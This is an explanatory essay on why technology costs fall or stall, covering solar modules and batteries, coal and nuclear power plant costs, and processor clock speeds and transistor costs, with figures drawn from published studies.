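Production was also growing very fast after 2001, so the faster decline doesn't mean that the learning rate had risen. Research reported in pv magazine Australia's *solar still largely underestimated* (2021) puts the learning rate for modules at 23% since 1976, almost the same as the estimate from Lafond and colleagues. An average over more than 40 years hides a five-year departure from the curve, so a good long-run fit is of little use to someone who has to buy panels during a shortage.

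### How the forecasts did

Nagy and colleagues forecast solar costs by fitting the generalised Moore's law to data from 1977 to 2009, ending just after the shortage. They predicted that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range shows the expected size of the error and is not a confidence interval, so an outcome outside it would not be very surprising.

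This forecast is for households, so it can't be fairly compared with the price of electricity from large solar farms, which is lower. Nagy and colleagues put the cost at large plants at about two-thirds of the household cost, so their forecast corresponds to roughly 4 cents for a large plant in 2020. Together with their forecast of 2 cents for households in 2030, this implies about 3.2 cents for large plants in 2022. pv magazine USA uses a round figure of 5 cents for large plants in that year, about 1.6 times the central forecast. The forecast was therefore too optimistic, but by less than the factor of two that Nagy and colleagues allowed for 2020.

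This score is only rough. The 5 cents is in later dollars, so inflation makes the forecast look somewhat worse than it was. But household systems may have become cheaper more slowly than solar farms, and if so, the forecast would do worse when judged on household systems. A proper score would need the 2020 cost of household solar electricity, calculated the same way as the 1977–2009 data.

Projections from the main energy models were much further off, in the opposite direction. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams made them using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform international climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection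 was below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year.

These differences compound over ten years. The average projection implied a final cost 3.9 times the actual one, and even a projected decline of 6% a year would have given 2.7 times the actual cost. Extending the 8.9% yearly decline in module costs from before 2001 would have given about twice the actual cost, which is also a poor forecast, but one that required no model of the energy system. Way and colleagues report that a forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law was far more accurate than the models' projections of the time.

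They also tested a version of Wright's law that includes random shocks by fitting it to early data for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers. Most later costs for the first three fell within its 95% range. The forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, which had a short and volatile record. As in the earlier hindcasts, the test used actual later production figures. The comparison with the energy models is also slightly unfair to the modellers, who usually call their results projections because they don't intend them as forecasts.

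The models were too pessimistic partly because modellers often assumed a cost floor. A model that includes Wright's law and optimises across all years at once will build enormous amounts of solar early to make it cheap, so modellers add limits like this to keep the results plausible. But solar costs repeatedly fell below the assumed floors. In 2021 Marta Victoria, one of the researchers behind the 23% figure, told pv magazine that the models used in reports by the UN's climate panel had solar reaching a minimum of €1 per watt in 2050, and that the average system already cost less.

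Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors and leave them out. Leaving them out seems right for solar so far, though a floor could still exist. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, thinks material costs are likely to create floors. After forecasting each component of cost separately, Baumgärtner expects solar electricity to keep getting cheaper but thinks wind may soon reach its floor.

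### What made modules cheaper

A learning rate reduces every cause of falling costs to one number. Kavlak and colleagues separated the causes by writing the cost per watt as an equation, which in simplified form is

C = (S + M + P·K^(−0.27)) / (W·y)

S is the cost of the silicon in a module, and M is the cost of other materials, such as glass and metal paste. P covers labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. These cost less per module as K, the number of modules a plant makes each year, increases. W is the module's power in watts, which depends on its efficiency at converting sunlight. The yield, y, is the share of production that passes inspection.

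The cost of silicon shows how the method works. It fell from $10.88 per watt in 1980 to $0.56 in 2001, a factor of about 19. The price of silicon per kilogram fell by a factor of 3.5, and the amount used per square centimetre of wafer fell by a factor of 2.9. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, a factor of 1.6, and yield from 75% to 86%, a factor of 1.15. The product of these four factors is also about 19. Because the factors multiply, Kavlak and colleagues divide the saving in proportion to the logarithm of each one. The lower price of silicon accounts for about 43% of the saving and the smaller quantity for about 36%. Efficiency and yield account for the rest.

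Applying this to all the costs gives these shares of the total decline. A negative share means the item made modules more expensive.

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Price of silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Amount of silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% | 11% |
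| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Plant costs not explained by size | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The last column mostly reflects the years before 2001, which account for $25 of the $28 saved per watt. After that, plant size mattered most. A typical plant went from making 13 megawatts of modules a year to making 1,000. This is a 41-fold increase in the number of modules, which according to the equation cuts labour, power and equipment costs per module by about 63%.

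Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each cause to research, economies of scale or learning by doing. They credit research with 59% of the decline from 1980 to 2012, scale with 22% and learning by doing with only 7%. These figures depend heavily on how they sorted the causes. They attributed all the savings from efficiency, wafer area and silicon use to research, plus half of those from other materials. They attributed only the savings from yield to learning by doing. They acknowledge that learning by doing may also have helped manufacturers make larger wafers and waste less silicon. If all the savings from wafer area and silicon use were counted as learning by doing, its share of the decline would be about a third.

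Demand mattered even though learning by doing accounted for a small share of the decline. Companies did much of the research and built the large plants because they expected to sell more panels, often with government support. Assuming that half the savings from research came from private companies, Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the decline to policies that expanded the market. Cumulative production in Wright's law is therefore a proxy for several things that grew with it.

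The individual causes can also run out at different times, which a single learning rate can't show. Yield had reached 95% by 2012, so raising it further could reduce costs only a little. Another tenfold increase in plant size would cut module costs by about 16%. Kavlak and colleagues also calculated that tenfold larger plants, perfect yield and a 25% improvement in everything else would together cut module costs to 44% of their 2012 level, or about $0.48 per watt.

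### Solar and battery prices in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 an entire solar farm cost about $0.50 per watt on average worldwide, according to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025). That is roughly the scenario's figure for the module alone. Most published studies still projected that solar farms would cost between $0.16 and $0.63 per watt in 2050, so the upper end of their range was already higher than the average cost in 2025.

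Part of the recent decline may come from companies selling at a loss. A polysilicon maker keeps running a plant as long as the price covers its cash costs, such as power, labour and raw materials, even if nothing is left to pay for the plant itself. In a glut, the price can therefore fall below the full cost of production without any improvement in technology. This happened in 2011 and 2012, when almost 30 Chinese producers suspended or abandoned production and some sold their stocks at dumping prices.

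Conditions were similar in December 2025. Polysilicon sold for $6.88 per kilogram, close to its 2020 low, while Chinese plants were still making more than customers needed and unsold stocks were growing. Silicon is now too small a part of a module's cost for this oversupply to distort module prices much. At that price, the silicon would cost less than 4 cents a watt even if modules used as much of it per watt as in 2012. Losses among makers of cells and modules could distort prices more.

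Lithium-ion battery prices also rose in 2022, when lithium and other materials became expensive. The research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) has surveyed pack prices since 2010, and 2022 was the only year up to 2025 in which they rose, according to McCarthy's *Chart*. The average fell from $139 per kilowatt-hour in 2023 to $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025).

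In December 2021, before the rise, BNEF said that packs could cost less than $100 by 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF* (2021). The 2024 price was clearly higher, but American consumer prices had risen by roughly 15% since the forecast. If the forecast was in 2021 dollars, as survey prices normally are, the 2024 price was almost exactly $100 in the same terms. Later falls in battery prices, like those in solar module prices, appear to have made up for the rise.

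In 2025 the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell another 8%, to $108 per kilowatt-hour, although battery metals had become more expensive. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the fall to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a shift to cheaper lithium iron phosphate cells. Only the shift to cheaper cells clearly lowers the cost of making a battery. The other two mainly reduce manufacturers' margins, and prices can rise again when the excess capacity disappears.

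The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose 5% in 2026, to $117 per kilowatt-hour. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111, presumably the earlier $108 adjusted for inflation. Packs for stationary storage rose 23%, to $89, while packs for electric vehicles rose 2%, to $104, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The average pack price was $145 in North America and $88 in China.

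Some of the causes are likely to be temporary. 陆 (2026) reports in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* that demand for storage exceeded expectations, some lithium iron phosphate cells ran short and raw materials became more expensive. The price of lithium carbonate has already fallen from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to around 80,000, which a battery executive estimates could cut the cost of storage systems by more than 15%. BNEF expects average pack prices to fall again in 2027.

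Taxes and trade barriers may last longer than a shortage of cells, because new factories can end the shortage but won't remove these charges. Tariffs and local-production rules helped push North American prices up 16% in 2026. China introduced a 2% consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries in September 2026 and will double it a year later. It also cut its export tax rebate from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will abolish it in January 2027.

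## Coal and nuclear plants: costs that flattened and costs that rose

Solar prices started falling again because silicon makers could end the shortage by building more plants. American coal-fired electricity got about 90% cheaper between 1902 and 1970, but the decline then stopped and had not resumed by 2006. In the United States and France, nuclear reactors became several times more expensive to build as utilities gained experience with them.

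### Coal: where the savings came from

In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik reconstruct the average cost of American coal-fired electricity from 1882 to 2006. Their formula, slightly simplified, adds up operation, fuel and capital:

cost per kilowatt-hour = O + (F + T)/(d·η) + B·k/(8,760·u)

O is the cost of operation and maintenance. In the fuel term, F is the price of coal at the mine, T is the cost of transporting the coal, d is the coal's energy content, and η is the plant's thermal efficiency, the share of that energy it turns into electricity. In the capital term, B is the construction cost per kilowatt of capacity, and k is the share of that cost the owner must repay each year, with interest, over 30 years. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and u is the capacity factor, the plant's actual output as a share of its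 maximum.

In 2006 prices, the cost fell from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 3 cents in 1970, then rose to nearly 5 cents by 2006. The table shows how many cents each part of the cost contributed to the change.

| Part of the cost | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal efficiency | −15.04 | +0.02 |
| Capacity factor | −7.03 | −0.08 |
| Construction cost | −3.38 | +1.54 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.94 | +0.17 |
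| Transport of coal | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Price of coal at the mine | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Energy content of coal | +1.01 | +0.25 |
| Interest rate | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Total | −27.24 | +1.76 |

More than half of the early saving came from higher thermal efficiency. The first plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. By about 1960 the average had reached 32–34%, and it stayed there for the next 50 years. The physics of the steam cycle limits a typical design to about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment leave about 70% of that. Hotter steam at higher pressure would raise the limit, but each extra dollar spent on materials would raise it less than the one before.

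American plants could still have become more efficient, since the best of them reached 40% efficiency in the 1960s and the average kept rising in Europe and Japan. But most of the possible gain had already been made. Raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut the fuel cost by 23%, while the industry's earlier improvement had cut it by a factor of more than ten. The capacity factor has a similar limit, because no plant can run more than 100% of the time.

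### Why fuel sets a floor

Once efficiency stopped improving, the fuel cost mostly followed the price of coal, which has fluctuated for about 130 years without a clear trend. McNerney and colleagues attribute this to commodity trading. If traders expected the price to rise quickly, they would buy coal now and hoard it, which would raise the price immediately. If they expected a steep fall, they would sell in advance. Such trading should remove any large, predictable trend and leave something close to a random walk.

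The data fit this explanation. When McNerney and colleagues predicted the logarithm of each year's price from that of the year before, they estimated a coefficient of 0.96 ± 0.05. A pure random walk has a coefficient of 1. They found no statistically significant drift. A slow decline would still be consistent with market theory, because it would be too small to trade on profitably. Better mining methods lowered the cost of coal while scarcity raised it, and McNerney and colleagues call it curious that the two balanced so evenly for so long.

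Fuel therefore sets a floor under total cost, and as the other costs fall, each doubling of cumulative production reduces the total by a smaller percentage. Suppose a product costs 100 units, of which 40 are fuel and never fall, while the other 60 fall 20% with each doubling. The first doubling saves 12 units, or 12% of the total. After four doublings, the non-fuel cost is about 25 units out of 65, so the fifth doubling saves about 5 units, or 8%. The tenth saves 1.6 units out of 48, or about 3%.

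A forecaster who measured the first doubling and expected a 12% fall every time would predict a cost of 28 units after ten doublings. The actual cost would be 46, even though non-fuel costs kept falling at the same rate with each doubling. The total cost would also become more sensitive to the price of fuel. A twofold rise in the fuel price would increase the total cost by 40% at the start, but by 86% after ten doublings. This is why McNerney and colleagues describe coal's cost floor as fluctuating.

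But construction, not the floor, accounted for about 88% of the net increase in the cost of electricity from 1970 to 2006. The cost of building a plant, per kilowatt, had fallen by a factor of 5.4 between 1902 and 1970, but it doubled by 1987 and then stayed roughly flat. The rising price of coal by itself added 64% to the cost of electricity from 1968 to 1978, but by 2006 coal cost slightly less than it had in 1970.

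Pollution laws account for part of the increase. Equipment to remove sulphur added about 15% to the cost of a plant, and cooling towers about 6%. New generating units also got smaller after 1970, which McNerney and colleagues estimate would have raised the cost per kilowatt by about 41% by 1989 if nothing else had changed. That estimate is rough because it relies on a scale effect measured only in units built between 1960 and 1980. Longer construction times and declining productivity among builders also contributed, but a large part of the increase remains unexplained.

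A coal plant with pollution controls is also a different product from one without them. McNerney and colleagues compare this change to the history of Ford's Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law quite well until Ford replaced it with better, more expensive cars. New requirements can end a cost decline even if builders are as skilled as before.

### France: standard reactors, rising costs

Reactors have low and fairly stable fuel and operating costs, so the cost of nuclear electricity depends mainly on construction. Researchers usually compare overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, as if the plant were built overnight.

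Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that reactor costs in France rose substantially, even though conditions there should have helped builders learn. One state utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches of the same design, under stable rules and with strong government support. It built 58 pressurised water reactors, which came to supply nearly 80% of the country's electricity. A longer version of the paper, *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (2009), gives the details. The table shows the successive designs, which Grubler calls series.

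| Series | Size (MW) | Reactors | Construction period | Average construction time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 |

Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, only EDF's total construction spending in each year. To estimate the cost per kilowatt, Grubler assumed that spending on each reactor rises to a peak midway through construction and then declines, and divided each year's total among the reactors under way. In 1998 francs, the estimated cost per kilowatt was about 4,200 in 1974, 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. For the last four reactors it was about 14,500, 3.5 times the figure for the first ones. Grubler repeated the calculation with 24 combinations of data and assumptions,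 and the ratio was always between about 3 and 4.

Grubler attributes most of the increase to design changes. EDF moved to larger reactors to save money, but more complicated sites and longer construction outweighed the savings. French industry also wanted to replace the American Westinghouse design it had been building under licence, and the N4, the first entirely French model, had serious technical problems. By then France had ordered more reactors than it needed, and EDF slowed construction to keep its skilled teams employed. Safety also improved, but Grubler doubts that this accounted for much of the increase, because safety was never the main reason for the new designs.

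This method spreads each year's spending over every reactor under construction, so it can't clearly separate a steady rise in costs from a jump at each new design. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque use more detailed reactor costs, which the French state auditor published in 2012, and conclude that earlier studies overstated the increase. They agree that later reactors cost more, but find that costs fell as EDF repeated reactors of the same size and type.

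Construction times also suggest that design changes raised costs. The average time rose only from 63 months to 67 over the 34 reactors of 900 megawatts, then nearly doubled over the next 24 reactors. But repetition does not seem to have taught builders to work faster, since the times for the first 34 did not fall.

### The dispute over 349 reactors

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the best-known attempt to look beyond the United States and France. It gives overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, which together had built 58% of the world's reactors. The Nordhaus here is Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours nuclear power, not the economist William Nordhaus.

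*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study, describes the American increase as an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell continuously in South Korea. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently tend to become more expensive.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected both the data and the conclusion. They argued that, of the seven countries, only South Korea showed falling costs in the modern era, and that its figures came from its own nuclear utility and were not independently audited. Early American reactors did get cheaper, but many were demonstration plants of a few tens or hundreds of megawatts, whose costs are a poor guide to the cost of a 1,000-megawatt reactor.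 The French auditor had also left out about €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, so the overnight total should have been €83 billion instead of €73 billion. The omission understates the cost of French reactors, but it affects the trend only if the missing costs fell mostly on the early or the late reactors.

The critics' main objection was that overnight costs leave out interest, which grows when construction takes longer. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that interest made up about 65% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1970s, compared with 35% for plants begun a decade earlier. That change would have raised the total cost by 86% even if the overnight cost had stayed the same.

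Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) responded in *Apples and oranges* that total costs reflect the financial conditions of each country and period so strongly that they hide any trend in construction itself. This is a fair point about the 1970s, when interest rates were high. If a builder pays 5% interest after inflation and spends evenly throughout construction, taking 12 years instead of 6 raises the total cost by about 17%, much less than 86%. Overnight costs are therefore the better measure of whether builders are improving, but a utility deciding whether to order a reactor needs the total. Applying one constant interest rate to the actual construction times would answer most of both objections.

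The two groups disagree less than their tone suggests. Both say that no single learning rate describes nuclear power, and that costs depend on each country's institutions. The data support the claim that cost escalation varied greatly between countries. The evidence that reactors can get steadily cheaper is much weaker, because it comes from South Korea alone.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

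Eash-Gates and colleagues examined 107 American plants and found that overnight costs more than doubled with each doubling of cumulative capacity, a learning rate of −115%. To see whether costs had fallen within particular designs, they looked at the four standard designs that had passed 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, the point at which industry guidelines predict that costs will fall. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. American plants with the same reactor often differed in the rest of the plant, and had different builders, so this result may not contradict the French evidence for standardisation.

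To find the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues used a government database that divides the cost of a plant into 61 accounts. The reactor in the database, a common Westinghouse model, stayed the same from 1976 to 1987, but the plant's cost rose rapidly. Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. They include engineering, supervision, scheduling and temporary buildings, but not the materials, equipment and labour that go directly into the plant. By 1987, labour of all kinds made up about two-thirds of the cost of a large American plant, according to *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026).

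The database's editors blamed a rapid increase in safety rules and designers' reactions to it. Designs kept changing during construction, so workers had to redo finished work, and morale suffered. In one survey, workers at six plants reported being unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials, tools or room to work, or had to wait for another crew.

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied one component more closely, the steel and concrete containment building that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Their model multiplies the volume of each material by the sum of its price and installation labour cost per cubic metre. This labour cost is the hourly wage divided by the volume a worker installs in an hour, so halving a worker's output doubles the labour cost.

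From 1976 to 1987, the containment design did not change, but the volume of steel that workers installed per hour fell about 40% and the volume of concrete about 50%. Productivity also declined in American construction as a whole, but nuclear productivity fell five to six times as fast. Nuclear power's trouble was therefore partly a wider problem in American construction, which had also made coal plants more expensive.

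The larger increase came between 1987 and 2017, when Westinghouse introduced the AP1000, a reactor that relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling. This made the plant simpler to operate in an accident, but builders had to separate the steel shell from the concrete around it. Each layer had to support itself, and the steel became five times as thick. Productivity was also far lower than planners expected. At two recent American AP1000 projects, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina, workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

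Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in the containment building's direct costs from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. They attribute another 30% or so to research and design changes, and most of the remaining 40% to poor management and morale, which they call "worsening despite doing". They used their own judgement to assign a cause to each change in the model. Safety was also one motive for the design changes, so regulation may account for more than 30%. The building's direct costs are only 3–4% of a plant's total, but workers pour concrete and place steel throughout a plant, so the productivity figures are relevant to the rest of it too.

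The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made reactors even more expensive and slower to build. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites the finding by Lovering and colleagues that reactors under construction at the time and finished afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. This comparison probably overstates the accident's effect, because reactors already running late were more likely to be unfinished in 1979. Costs had also started rising before the accident. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs in seven countries switched from falling to rising in the late 1960s and 1970s, and Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations came before the accident.

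### China and South Korea

Over the past two decades, China has been the main country to expand its reactor fleet consistently and on a large scale, with 58 reactors operating in 2024 and more than 30 under construction. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese overnight costs had halved by the early 2000s and have since stayed largely stable. Overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s.

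The recent increase in French nuclear costs is larger than the original chart showed. Liu and colleagues used a minimum of $4 per watt for Flamanville 3, the newest French reactor. They later added a correction saying that the French state auditor, in a 2025 review, put the overnight cost above $10 per watt.

Liu explained the Chinese data in a talk at Harvard, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. No independently audited costs exist, so the data come from news reports, statistical yearbooks and environmental assessments. Liu tried to use final costs instead of initial budgets, which matters because some projects overran badly; the Taishan plant cost about 70% more than planned. Liu then subtracted the interest that each plant would have paid during construction at 3.5% a year. The results are therefore less certain than a published account from the builder would be, but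 errors are unlikely to hide an increase on the American scale.

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to Chinese companies replacing foreign suppliers. Some components, such as tubes, ring cranes and charging pumps, cost half as much when made in China. Plants with a larger share of Chinese content were also cheaper, but several of the foreign models had never been built in China before, which would have made them expensive anyway. China's stable regulation and steady orders probably also helped. Nye, in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, also credits cheap state finance. This finance makes nuclear electricity cheaper and encourages companies to build, but it can't directly explain low overnight costs, which exclude interest.

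A country can make the saving from replacing imports only once. China built most of its reactors after costs had levelled off, so the experience from these reactors apparently did little to reduce costs further. Liu reached a similar conclusion from the two main domestic designs, finding no statistically significant learning for one of them. Costs did fall for the other, but its builders were also buying more from Chinese suppliers and putting up to six reactors on one site, so Liu could not isolate the effect of experience. Chinese reactor costs have not escalated, but they have not followed a learning curve like that of solar panels either. By the definition used here, they have stalled, though at a low level.

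The evidence for South Korea is older and weaker. Its utility first imported large foreign reactors and only later developed its own design, and a single company owns, designs and operates the whole fleet. Liu and colleagues still treat the country as a success and credit a domestic supply chain like China's, but they support this with the 2016 study and a paper from 1999. Atouife and Jenkins also point to South Korea, but neither group adds new Korean cost data to replace the unaudited figures. Japan offers some further support, since Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a study that found stable costs there between 1980 and 2011.

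These cases are strong evidence that reactors need not become more expensive. Companies in different countries have built similar pressurised water reactors with very different results. China typically finishes one in five or six years, about half the time it takes France or the United States. But no country has audited records of large reactors getting steadily cheaper over decades, so flat costs are the best outcome the evidence clearly supports.

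### What the explanations predict for new and small reactors

Many companies now want to build small modular reactors, which produce a few hundred megawatts or less and would be partly assembled in factories. Amazon and Google are investing in them to power data centres. Whether small reactors will be cheaper than large ones depends on why large reactors became so expensive.

If changing regulations were the main cause of rising nuclear costs, settled rules would help large and small reactors alike. A small reactor's main advantage would be that it takes less time to build, which leaves less time for the rules to change. Regulation clearly mattered in the United States, where nuclear productivity dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980. But it can't be the whole explanation, because costs also rose in France, where regulation was stable.

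If the loss of standard designs was the main cause of rising nuclear costs, the first reactor of any new type will be expensive and building more of the same type will lower the cost. France provides the best evidence for this, and China's first reactors of each newer type also cost more and took longer. Buyers of small reactors may lose this benefit by dividing their orders among too many designs. *Can They Compete?* (2024) cites an assessment of 19 small and advanced reactor concepts. With a 10% learning rate and 64 reactors ordered, the last reactor costs 53% as much as the first if all share one design, but the last of each design costs 81% as much as its first if the orders are split equally among 16 designs.

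Stop-start ordering would instead make the first reactors after a long gap expensive, whatever their size, because experienced crews and suppliers leave when orders stop. Costs should then fall only if orders continue. This explanation fits Vogtle, which followed a gap of about 30 years in new American construction, but it can't explain why costs rose during the busiest years of the American and French programmes.

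From 2017 to 2022, South Korea's government planned to phase out nuclear power, but a later plan raises capacity from 24.7 gigawatts in 2023 to 35.2 gigawatts in 2038, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea*. If continuity kept Korean costs down, the next reactors should cost more than the last ones built before the interruption.

One explanation for the rising cost of large reactors is that they are huge, complex projects built on site. This explanation is the most favourable to small reactors. Koomey and colleagues distinguish between making each unit larger, as reactor builders did, and making more units in a factory, as solar manufacturers did. They argue that the second approach has been far more effective at reducing costs. If they are right, factory-built reactors should get cheaper with experience while large ones still do not.

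However, moving work to a factory doesn't remove the work on site. The AP1000 already used prefabricated steel and concrete modules, but workers still had to weld, pipe, wire and inspect them, and overall productivity did not improve. The remaining site work limits how far costs can fall. If two-thirds of a small reactor's cost stayed on site and never fell, and the factory-made third fell 20% per doubling, the first doubling would cut the total cost by less than 7%, and the total could never fall by more than a third.

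Small reactors also lose economies of scale. McNerney and colleagues used an estimate for coal units which implies that a unit a quarter of the size costs about 29% more per kilowatt. Nuclear reactors may differ, but the figure allows a rough calculation. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of fusion costs, reports that past learning rates for nuclear fission were sometimes negative, and that the positive ones ranged from 2% to 15%. At a 15% learning rate, costs would fall enough to offset the lost economies of scale by the third small reactor, while at 2% it would take about 6,000 reactors.

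Some energy models assume that overnight costs will fall to $5,000 per kilowatt, or even $2,000. Liu puts Vogtle at about $15,000. Cutting that to $5,000 would take almost seven doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 15%, and nearly 18 at the 6% that one international guideline recommends. Starting from a single reactor, 18 doublings would mean more than 200,000 reactors. If costs fall that far, most of the saving will have to come from avoiding the delays, rework and low productivity that made Vogtle expensive, which builders could begin to do with the next few reactors.

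## Processor chips: which measures stalled and which kept improving

Several measures of progress in processor chips began to diverge about 20 years ago. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, and the cost of a transistor may have levelled off in the early 2010s. Yet the amount of AI computing that a dollar buys grew by about half each year from 2023 to 2025.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

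A processor consists of transistors, microscopic switches that turn on and off in time with a clock. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how chipmakers could make transistors smaller and faster without increasing the heat from each square centimetre of chip. Their method, called Dennard scaling, follows from the formula for the power that switching uses:

P = A·C·V²·f

Here, A is the share of transistors that switch in each cycle, C is the capacitance they have to charge, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency (eeNews Europe, *Overcoming the embedded CPU performance wall*).

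If a new generation of chips shrinks every length by a factor of 1.41, the square root of 2, each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Each transistor's capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.41, and it can switch 1.41 times as fast. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame show that if the voltage falls by the same factor, the energy per switch falls by a factor of about 2.8, the cube of 1.41. The table compares this with scaling at constant voltage.

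| Change per generation | Voltage falls (Dennard scaling) | Voltage fixed, clock gets faster | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the chip | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Clock speed | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | ×1 |
| Energy per switch | ×0.35 | ×0.71 | ×0.71 |
| Power of the whole chip | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.4 |

With a fixed voltage and a faster clock, a chip would use eight times as much power after three generations. Growth at that rate would soon produce more heat than any affordable cooling system could remove.

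Chipmakers had to stop lowering the voltage because transistors leak current. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. To keep it fast at a lower supply voltage, designers must lower the threshold too. Each tenth of a volt they take off the threshold raises the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor roughly tenfold. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026), further voltage cuts became difficult below about 1 volt. The insulating layer under the gate also began to leak significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 chipmakers replaced this layer with new materials such as hafnium oxide, which solved the leakage through the layer but not the leakage through switched-off transistors.

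Intel introduced a 3.6 GHz Pentium in 2004, and its i7 processors ten years later ran at 3.5 GHz, with short bursts at 3.9, according to Sperling (2014). Transistor counts kept rising because they depend on how finely a factory can print a pattern, which has little to do with voltage. *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, by Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, describes how the industry used the extra transistors from 2004 onwards to put more processing units, or cores, on each chip.

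Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them, and Sperling notes that most software in 2014 still couldn't. AI programs can, because training and running a model consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which thousands of small processing units can do at the same time. Ordinary software was therefore hurt much more than AI when clock speeds stopped rising.

Clock speed has stalled for about 20 years, even though the industry has made far more chips in that time than in all the years before. Like the thermal efficiency of coal plants, clock speed reached physical limits that more experience did not remove.

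### Did the cost of a transistor stop falling?

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a square millimetre of finished silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. For decades, the cost per square millimetre changed little while the number of transistors on it doubled every few years. If the cost of processing a square millimetre rises as fast as transistor density, the cost per transistor stays flat even though transistors keep shrinking.

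Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* reports that the cost per transistor followed Moore's law fairly well from 2004 to 2012, then started to level off and has not kept up since. Its evidence is a single chart adapted from a 2019 talk by Steve Mollenkopf, then the chief executive of Qualcomm, which designs phone chips. The chart ends around 2016 and shows only relative costs.

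Qualcomm also owns no leading-edge factories and pays other companies to make its chips, so its cost per transistor includes their profit. That profit can be large. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had a gross margin of 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, which means customers paid about three times what production cost. A flat line in Qualcomm's data could mean that manufacturing stopped getting cheaper, or that manufacturers kept more of the savings.

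Intel, which makes its own chips, disagreed. In 2017 it told analysts that its cost per transistor was still falling, because packing transistors more densely more than offset the rising cost of each wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips). But part of Intel's case rested on its next manufacturing process, 10-nanometre, which arrived years late. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the answer. Qualcomm wanted support for new approaches to chip design, and Intel wanted investors to believe that its factories gave it an advantage.

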